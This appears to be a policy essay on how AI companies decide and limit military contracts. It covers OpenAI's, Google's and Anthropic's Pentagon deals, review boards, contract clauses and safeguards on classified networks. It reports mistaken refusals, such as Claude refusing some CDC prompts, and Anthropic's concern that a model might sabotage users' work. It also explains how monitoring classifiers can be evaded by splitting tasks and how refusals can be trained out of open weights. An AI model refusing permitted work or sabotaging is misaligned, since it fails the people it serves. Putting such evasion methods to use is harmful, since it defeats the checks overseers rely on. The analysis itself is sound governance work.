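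A review board can't replace a law, but Axon's board kept face matching out of the company's cameras for years while legislators did not act. Its members also learned about products that the public would otherwise have discovered only on release. The board's good reputation made the resignations more damaging to Axon. A board is most likely to give a company false respectability when its members can't speak publicly, because the company can then use their names without disclosing their opinions.

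A related danger, noted by Schuett and colleagues, is that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A board that meets twice a year can't replace the specialists who test a drone in snow, so it should return a weak evidence file instead of trying to fix it.

Boards also often know too little. Axon's board was well informed about the technology but didn't know what the chief executive was about to announce. Having a board member attend executives' strategy meetings might have fixed that, whereas better access to test reports wouldn't have.

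Delay is the objection that armies will take most seriously. The review of Axon's drone took more than a year, during which police shot and killed about 1,000 people. Axon estimated that officers could have used a drone in 57 percent of fatal shootings, although it didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. If that figure were roughly right, a slow review of a finished drone could lead to many deaths, though Axon had no finished drone to hold back. A company with urgent military customers could let three board members grant temporary approval within a few days, and have the full board review the request before that approval expires.

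### How to recognise a working board

An outsider can learn a good deal from a few records:

- Refusals and changes. The company or the board should be able to name some, or at least count them. A board that has never changed anything may be seeing only easy cases.
- Dates. If the company announced a product before the board gave its opinion, the review probably had little influence on the decision.
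- Rejected advice. Management's written replies show whether it engaged with the board's reasons.
- Coverage. A board that sees three products out of fifty can't vouch for the other forty-seven, and the company should say which three they were.
- Departures. Members who leave should be free to explain why, and the company should keep their reports online.

Famous members, a list of principles and publicity photographs are weak evidence that a review board can refuse a project, because a company can arrange all three without giving up any control over its decisions.

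Axon's board would have done well on most of these tests in 2021, because it had stopped one feature, changed others, and published its reasons. It failed a year later, when the chief executive badly wanted something the board had not reviewed. The best evidence of a board's strength is therefore a case in which management wanted a sale and had a customer ready, but dropped or changed the deal because the board objected.

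## The executive decision, deadlines and staff dissent

After the specialists and any review board have given their views, an executive decides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish who approves their military contracts. They do publish how they approve new models for release, and these are their most formal procedures for refusing something they would like to sell. An outsider might assume that military contracts go through them too.

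### Who approves a new model

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders first examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The executives it advises appoint its members to one-year terms. Those executives can also decide without the group, so it cannot hold up a decision.

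OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, so the directors should hear about a release in time to object. The update named Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair.

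Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, must both approve it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body meant to help the company achieve its public benefit mission. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

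The board and the Trust must approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this rule as applying when the decision rests "partly" on such a comparison. The policy itself requires the comparison to play "a major role", so someone has to judge how much it mattered.

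Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google also has an AGI Futures Council, whose members include senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The council only makes recommendations, mostly about the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence.

### Do these approvals cover the customer?

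These procedures are mainly for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the published descriptions, no one is responsible for deciding whether a particular army should be a customer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It is concerned with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model. The two mistaken Patriot attacks in 2003 killed three people, so a weapon could repeat such errors without any single incident reaching either threshold.

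Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar list of risks. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. Even an excellent safety case of this kind could omit who will use the model to choose trucks to attack.

Anthropic comes closest to covering customers, because its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews "major contracts", but only for consistency with the scaling policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. One of those risks is that a model people rely on heavily might sabotage their work, and Anthropic expects this could eventually apply to AI systems inside governments. The officer could therefore object to a Pentagon contract on the grounds that Claude might undermine a system troops depend on. A separate usage policy covers whether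 Claude should help select targets.

A good reason to keep the two decisions apart is that people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus may know little about the law of war or a particular army's record. However, a contract can change the safeguards that the release decision relied on. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon requires it to help modify safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Approval of Gemini with its usual filters doesn't necessarily cover a modified version. A lab could solve this by having the people who approved the release review any contract that gives the customer weaker or different safeguards.

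Outsiders have to infer who approves the contracts themselves. The announcement of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement lists only "OpenAI" as its author and names neither the negotiators nor the person who signed. Since the chief executive has the final say on releases, the chief executive or a delegate presumably approved this contract too. Court records show that Dario Amodei personally explained Anthropic's limits to the Pentagon. This is good evidence that he took part in the decision, but it doesn't show who else had to agree.

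### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Anthropic's limits on military use. The main events took ten days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | OpenAI and the Pentagon reach an agreement on classified use |
| Saturday, February 28 | OpenAI announces it and publishes part of the contract |
| Monday, March 2 | OpenAI announces added language on surveillance |
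| Saturday, March 7 | Caitlin Kalinowski announces her resignation |
| Monday, March 9 | OpenAI issues a statement about what her job had been |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for signing. OpenAI thought the US military needed strong AI models, and it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, but the dispute still went to court. OpenAI's wish to calm the conflict helps explain the hurry, because an agreement could do that only if it came quickly.

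OpenAI had done some preparation before the agreement. It had earlier stayed out of classified work because it felt its safeguards weren't ready, and it had been working on them since. Its announcement gives no start date for the negotiations, so outsiders can't tell whether executives spent weeks on the text or only days.

OpenAI's amendment to its Pentagon contract is the best evidence that the review needed more time. On February 28 OpenAI was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Two days later it announced new wording that explicitly ruled out deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI presented the additions as clarifying its principles, but a reviewer worried about surveillance would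 probably have asked about purchased data and the NSA on first reading the contract.

The Pentagon accepted the new wording within three days, so OpenAI might have been able to get it before signing. But the Pentagon may have agreed only because the deal had become public and both sides wanted to reassure people, in which case waiting would have gained OpenAI less.

### Kalinowski's resignation

Kalinowski had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024 (Oreskovic, *High-profile OpenAI departure Pentagon deal shows the storm is not blowing over*, 2026). She thought the company had not taken enough time before agreeing to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks (Reuters, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, 2026). She was concerned about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation,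 which she called "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

In posts quoted by Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that AI has an important role in national security and that she deeply respected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its limits well enough. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear. That answers an objection to the limits themselves, but it doesn't explain how long anyone discussed them or who had a chance to object.

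OpenAI also disputed headlines that called her its head of robotics. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), the company said she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, which Aditya Ramesh led. This matters a little for judging her complaint, because reviewing the Pentagon contract was probably not her job, and she may not have known about all the discussions. But if a senior person who worked on robots didn't know how OpenAI had settled its position on lethal autonomy, the company had at least failed to explain the decision to its own staff.

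Her resignation came five days after the surveillance amendment, so it can't have caused the amendment, although earlier objections from her or her colleagues might have contributed. There seems to be no public sign that the resignation itself changed the contract. Axon paused its Taser drone after most of its ethics board resigned, but those members had lent the company their reputations as a group, whereas OpenAI lost one manager and could carry on without her.

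### From Project Maven to the 2026 letter

Staff have sometimes had much more influence. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, and its ban on weapons work lasted until February 2025, so for more than six years the protest probably affected which contracts Google would consider.

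The people who signed the petition to keep Google out of the work got what they wanted, but any who hoped to prevent the work itself did not, because the Pentagon continued it with Palantir. It has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

In April 2026, more than 600 employees sent a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to reject classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that refusing was the only way to prevent misuse of Google's AI. They had a point, since Google can't see how the Pentagon uses its models in classified work. But Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified use the same day they delivered the letter, and there is no public evidence that the letter changed the terms.

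The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition, but other differences may matter more in explaining why it failed. The petition's supporters needed Google only to let an existing contract end, whereas the letter's signers asked it to turn down a deal that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers, so a refusal would have slowed it less. By 2026, Google no longer had a published ban on weapons work that employees could accuse it of breaking.

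Google left the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February, two months before the letter. If its internal ethics review caused the withdrawal, then a small group looking at one project achieved more than the 600 people who objected to a signed agreement. The reviewers had the advantage of knowing about the project while Google could still withdraw easily. Most employees hear about a classified contract only when the press does, after managers have made promises to the customer.

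### Preparing for a customer in a hurry

Executives can predict most of this pressure and prepare for it. The easiest way to prepare is to decide, before negotiations start, what the company will refuse. Suppose an integrator's directors agree in January not to supply drones that pick their own targets where civilians live. In June an army offers a large contract for such a drone and wants an answer by Friday. The negotiator can truthfully reply that she has no authority to change the rule, which gives the army less reason to press her. If the army insists, the directors have to decide openly whether to change the rule, so the negotiator can't gradually concede it over a week of phone calls.

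The limit must be specific enough to use. "No autonomous weapons" doesn't settle whether a model may rank targets for an officer who has 15 seconds to approve each one. A company can test its wording on a few hard cases like this and write down the answers. It can still be penalized for keeping a clear limit. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to give up its last two limits.

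A second signature is useful if the second person can refuse and doesn't depend on the first for their job. For military customers, that person could be a general counsel or safety chief whom only the directors can dismiss. Anthropic's special rule for comparisons with competitors is also worth copying. Executives under pressure will often argue that a rival will make the sale if they don't. This may well be true, but it could justify almost any sale, so a company could require the directors' approval whenever the case for a contract depends on it.

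**A minimum review period** gives people time to notice what the negotiators missed. If OpenAI had waited five working days after agreeing the text, it would have signed on March 6, and the surveillance wording of March 2 could have gone into the original contract. A review of five working days would also have fitted within the 12-day entry period for the drone swarm contest.

Real emergencies need a faster route. OpenAI's framework has a "fast track" so that the Safety Advisory Group can respond quickly to a sudden danger, but a customer's deadline is a weaker reason to hurry. The customer should have to explain what harm a week's delay would cause. An army that only wants to make an announcement before a conference can wait, but if it needs image analysis to find earthquake survivors, the company could approve that single use for two weeks and complete the review in the meantime.

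The executive should also **write down the reasons** before signing, because reasons written afterwards tend to become a defence of the decision. A page is enough if it lists the missing evidence and the people who objected. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". The same requirement would work equally well for decisions about customers. OpenAI's case for the Pentagon agreement relied partly on running its models only in the cloud, so a request to put one on a drone should reopen the decision.

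### Dissent inside the company

Anthropic has a detailed process for staff who think the company is breaking its scaling policy. They can report anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. In March Anthropic published a revised version that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI's staff can also raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it.

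These processes are less useful to an employee who thinks the company has chosen the wrong customer, because there is no violation to report unless the contract breaks a rule. A company that wants to hear such disagreements has to say they are welcome and name someone outside the sales team to receive them. It can add each objection to the evidence file without the employee's name, and the executive can answer it in the written reasons for the decision.

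Classified work makes it hard to consult staff because few employees are allowed to know that a contract exists. The company can still consult them in advance about kinds of work, such as whether it should ever help choose targets, without mentioning a customer. Employees who work on a classified contract need someone with clearance to complain to, or they will have to either stay silent or break the law.

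The directors should also hear about a military contract before the company delivers the model. A quarterly summary may be soon enough for an office chatbot, but directors of a US supplier who learn of a military contract three months later may no longer be able to reverse it, because NSPM-11 limits switching systems off.

### The case for executive discretion

An executive who has to collect signatures, wait five days and answer anonymous objections may lose a contract to a less scrupulous competitor. In a war, soldiers may also die if their army's drones are failing under jamming and the new model they need is delayed while a company's lawyers argue over the definition of a target.

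Secrecy is another reason to limit the number of people involved. Staff who write an open letter about a classified contract usually haven't read the contract, and may be wrong about what it allows. Nobody elected them, and they don't speak for all their colleagues, as the disappointment among Google's drone swarm team showed.

Executives also have to consider things that no specialist is responsible for. For example, OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. A safety team asked only about the contract's risks would have had no reason to weigh that goal, but it could have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had succeeded.

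The best argument for executive discretion is that one person can be held responsible. Directors who dislike a chief executive's decision can replace the chief executive. If six people sign, each can blame the other five, and a cautious committee may refuse every sale because nobody will criticise it for one that never happened.

This argument supports leaving the final decision with one executive, but it doesn't support keeping the decision-maker's name or reasons from the directors. It also doesn't justify starting negotiations without agreed limits, since setting limits in advance saves time later. The waiting period is harder to defend when a customer has a genuine emergency, so it needs an exception for those cases. The labs could immediately publish the job title of the person who approves military contracts, since this would reveal nothing about any mission.

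## Writing the limits into contracts and technology

When an executive approves a sale with conditions, the supplier needs a way to make sure the customer keeps to them after delivery. It can write them into the contract, build them into the product, or do both. A contract term gives the supplier grounds to object once it learns of a breach, while a technical safeguard may prevent the breach or reveal it. Suppliers to the US military now have less room to negotiate contract terms than they did in 2025.

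### The "any lawful use" order

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reads that phrase as covering technical limits too, such as a model's refusals.

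Under the order, a supplier can still negotiate where the model runs, which agencies may use it, who operates the filters and how to settle disputes. It can also sell a system with a narrower function. For example, a lab that delivers only a vehicle recogniser doesn't need a clause against using it to read people's messages, because the software can't do that.

How much a supplier can restrict also depends on the acquisition pathway and the type of contract, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Ordinary federal contracts include standard rules for disputes. Under an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible type that the Pentagon reportedly uses for many AI deals, the parties have only the protections they negotiate. If a lab sells through an integrator, its limits may sit in a separate commercial contract that the Pentagon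 never signed. The lab still faces the threat of termination, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extends to subcontractors.

A supplier's important limits on use have to be in the contract itself, because government terms can override its published usage policy. Since October 19, a standard clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has overridden any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service in the AI contracts it covers, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

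### OpenAI's weapons clause

OpenAI has published part of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently" direct autonomous weapons, but only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities require a person to approve.

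The weapons clause forbids very little today, because few rules require human control. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, finds no relevant limit in US statutes. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it bans no type of weapon and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If the truck-hunting drone had passed senior review, its attacks on trucks that no operator had selected would not obviously break the weapons clause.

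The former CIA lawyer's conclusion that the clause "effectively achieves nothing" is slightly too harsh. "Human judgment" is arguably a form of human control, in which case a weapon that broke the directive would also break the contract, and OpenAI could end the agreement. But the clause would only repeat a rule that the Pentagon already has to follow.

OpenAI describes its limit as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause is narrower. OpenAI's model would stay out of the truck-hunting drone mainly because a different term confines the model to the cloud.

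The clause could also weaken if the policy behind it changed. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year. If a new version dropped the requirement for human judgment, and the contract follows whatever policy is current, the clause would immediately lose its main basis.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the old standard would still apply. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, only in a sentence about testing, while the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. The full contract may settle the point, but outsiders can't read it.

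Stricter rules would be simpler to deal with. If Congress required operators to be able to stop every autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to comply whatever the contract said. A supplier can therefore protect itself by attaching a copy of the policy to the contract and agreeing that later versions apply only where they are stricter.

### The surveillance terms

OpenAI's original surveillance terms mostly listed existing law. They required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with two intelligence statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. They also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". A large surveillance programme with some legal constraints could have satisfied that wording.

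The March 2 amendment is stronger. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The ban expressly covers deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. If an officer asked the model to reconstruct a named American's movements from purchased phone locations, the request would break the contract on any natural reading.

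*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) suggests that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the deal leave other cases unclear. For example, US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were American, the military would have acquired data on nearly a million Americans, and it could have said that it didn't do so intentionally.

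The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased information, which helps, but the contract doesn't seem to define "tracking" or "monitoring". The former CIA lawyer points out that the phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners on temporary visits.

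The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement before they can use OpenAI's services. This limit is useful because it depends on who the user is, which is easier to check than what the user intends. The published terms don't address Laperruque's question of whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a request on its behalf.

A change in the law would affect some of these terms more than others. A president can rewrite the executive order, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, so the original terms could loosen without a vote in Congress. The sentence about deliberate tracking is less vulnerable because it describes the forbidden conduct directly. But the limit it explains begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that the contract allows whatever the law allows.

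### Who interprets the contract

Laperruque found it odd that the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that looked like the ones it had just rejected from Anthropic. Tillipman attributes the different outcomes to who would interpret the limits under each proposal. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, while OpenAI defined its limits by reference to law and Pentagon policy. The government is the first to interpret those, and during an operation it is often the only one.

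If OpenAI disagreed with an interpretation, its remedies would probably come too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can recover money later, perhaps after several years. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the use it objected to would already have happened. The supplier would also have to show a breach, which could be difficult because courts have decided few national security cases and many things are at least arguably lawful.

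The former CIA lawyer would prefer procedural limits, such as a right for the supplier to review new kinds of use and withdraw from bad ones. The Pentagon has reacted badly to something similar. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy, though an officer would understandably dislike having to phone a company during an attack.

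A supplier can avoid that problem by reviewing categories of use in advance. For the vehicle-spotting drone, an integrator might propose two terms to an army that is willing to accept limits:

- The army may not send the model's output to a weapon unless an operator has first selected the vehicle on the screen.
- Before the army uses the model for a new purpose, it tells the integrator, which has ten working days to object. Uses already approved continue in the meantime.

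The first term doesn't mention any law, so no change in the law can loosen it. The second doesn't require anyone to phone the company during an operation. The Pentagon would probably reject both under the "any lawful use" order, but allied armies and police forces can still accept them.

### OpenAI's case for several layers

OpenAI says it doesn't rely on the contract alone to address these weaknesses. It argues that other labs reduced or removed their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI kept control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model. It also runs the model only in the cloud and keeps staff with security clearances involved. If one of these layers misses a forbidden use, another may catch it.

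This is a good argument in principle. A bare prohibition works only if the customer obeys it or the supplier finds out about a breach, whereas a filter can work even if the two disagree about what the contract means. Tillipman, who is critical of the agreement, accepts that the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection.

Critics doubt that the layers will hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, though his company was a rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's filter or the promise of "all lawful purposes" prevails when the filter blocks a lawful request. The published terms don't specify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped its models would be good enough for the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the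 layers will last only while OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives.

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks requests arguably prevents use. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon approved the filter when it signed the contract, but a later update that blocked more requests might need new approval. There seems to be no public account of whether the memorandum changed OpenAI's arrangement.

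### What each safeguard can do on a classified network

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment only | Nothing by itself, but the operator of the data centre can record requests | Use on a drone that has lost its connection | The supplier may not be the operator |
| Classifiers run by the supplier | Requests or answers that look forbidden | The same requests, if the supplier may block them | Harmless wording can hide the purpose |
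| Cleared staff on site | Projects they work on or hear about | Nothing directly, but they can object | They see what the customer shows them |
| Model training | Nothing that the supplier can see | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden | The model can't check what a user will do with its answer |
| No edge devices | Nothing | Running the model on board a weapon | The customer can choose another model |

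**Cloud deployment** is the basis for much of OpenAI's plan. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has to work under jamming, but a drone with a good connection could send pictures to a data centre and receive a target in return. A model in the cloud could also assign targets to a whole group of drones.

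Cloud deployment also doesn't establish who is in control, because the government or a contractor may operate the data centre. A lab that relies on this safeguard needs the contract to state who holds the logs and who can cut off access.

**Classifiers** are programs, often smaller AI models, that score each request or answer and can flag or block it. They would have a fair chance of catching an officer who typed "track this American journalist", but much less chance with "which of these vehicles are trucks?", which could come from a traffic planner or from software choosing what to attack. A user can also split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking questions.

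Even an accurate classifier creates a lot of work. Suppose military users send a million requests a day and 100 of them break the contract. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Someone with a security clearance has to read nearly 1,100 requests a day. If the classifier instead blocks flagged requests automatically, it stops about 1,000 permitted requests a day, which is the kind of interference the Pentagon wants to avoid.

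Cleared staff can supply context that a classifier lacks. An engineer who helps a unit connect the model to its mapping software will probably learn what the maps are for. But the customer controls which rooms and projects the engineer has access to, and an engineer who finds something worrying can't describe it to colleagues who lack clearances. OpenAI hasn't published how many staff it will send or whether they can suspend a project, though Altman has told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

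**Model training** is the only one of these safeguards built into the model itself. A model trained to refuse certain requests will tend to refuse them even on a network the lab can't see. The main drawback is that the model also refuses some legitimate requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but the model can't verify who is asking.

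Armed forces constantly run into mistaken refusals, since much of their ordinary business sounds dangerous. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). The phrase could mean fewer mistaken refusals, which is a reasonable request, or the removal of refusals that the lab intended, which is more worrying.

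**Excluding edge devices** is the easiest limit for a supplier to enforce, because the supplier only has to withhold the model's parameters. It doesn't have to monitor the customer or trust the customer's account of its mission. But this limit also rules out harmless uses, such as a rescue drone searching for people in a valley without a signal.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon before their dispute shows how little control a supplier may keep in practice. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms in March 2025. In August 2026, the court hearing Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk described Claude Gov's safeguards in an order. Anthropic lost a ruling on the designation a month later (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation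 as a 'supply-chain risk'*), but the order is still the best public description of the technology.

The commercial version of Claude has three protections: training, software that monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov kept at least part of the training, but its monitoring was much weaker. The monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

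That left the usage policy, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. It couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test before replacing the old one. OpenAI's criticism of labs that rely on usage policies therefore fairly describes Claude Gov.

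The same facts helped Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, and Anthropic could show that it had no way to do so. A supplier that can block a forbidden use can also block a permitted one, by mistake or on purpose, so a commander has reason to worry about a supplier with that power.

The risk scores could be the basis for a compromise. The Pentagon could keep the scores and let a cleared inspector, from its own inspector general or an agreed outside body, examine the worst cases and report breaches to both sides. The supplier would learn whether the customer was keeping to the contract but could not interrupt an operation. This would not prevent the first breach, but the contract's limits would depend much less on trust.

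### Google's classified agreement

Google's April 2026 agreement gives the Pentagon access to Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Its main limit, as quoted by The Next Web, is that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, the limit expressly includes target selection and applies whether or not another policy requires human control. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and The Next Web considers the wording advisory. Nobody has defined "appropriate" oversight. A loose reading would permit domestic mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it, since the final phrase, on oversight, could apply to both surveillance and weapons.

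Google's technical controls are weaker than those OpenAI describes. OpenAI says it controls its own filters, while Google has agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. Google also can't see what happens on the classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so it has to rely on a sentence in its contract about what the Pentagon should not do.

Toh and Mullins (2026) observe in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals the Pentagon made after its break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. This is an improvement for anyone who thinks an elected government should have that control, but it also means Google's agreement offers little reassurance to people who were counting on the supplier to provide a check.

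### Open-weight models

None of these arrangements helps much once a customer has an open-weight model. An integrator can download one, retrain it on pictures of military vehicles, compress it and install it on a drone that never connects to the internet. The developer has no server on which to run a classifier, no staff on site and no access to cut off, and it may never learn that the drone exists.

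The downloaded copy would still have the refusals from its original training, but the integrator can retrain the model to remove them. A model that only labels vehicles in pictures may have no refusals to remove, since labelling a truck is harmless unless someone connects the label to a weapon.

The only remaining limit is the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 bans military uses, with exceptions for allied governments. A company with assets and a reputation might obey it to avoid a lawsuit, but an army at war with the developer's country will not. Other licences don't restrict military use at all. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for any purpose, in April 2026, the same month it was negotiating limits on Gemini with the Pentagon.

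OpenAI's limits have a similar gap. Its Pentagon agreement, announced in February, keeps its models off edge devices, but OpenAI has also released open-weight models that can run on them. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a note from a Georgetown University research centre, describes significant interest from the military and its contractors, who want AI they can customise and run offline. A contractor could presumably put an open-weight model on a drone without the agreement applying.

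Open-weight models that fit on a drone are usually less capable than the best cloud models, and Li and colleagues found that small models gave much worse legal advice after compression. A lab that refuses edge deployment may therefore lead a customer to use a less reliable model. That isn't a sufficient reason to supply the better one, because the better model might also make the customer willing to attempt attacks it would otherwise leave to a person. A lab that publishes open weights should review military uses before release, while it can still decide what the model will be able to do.

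## When the government rejects the supplier's limits

A supplier that insists on limits normally risks losing only the sale. When Anthropic kept two limits in its terms for the Pentagon, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Two courts have since ruled on the government's actions, with opposite results.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship until autumn 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already banned using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not called either ban a security risk.

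The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. From December 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft wording. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By February both sides were also arguing in public.

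On February 24 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it can bar the product from government systems and contractors' work. Calling Claude too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with treating it as too important to do without.

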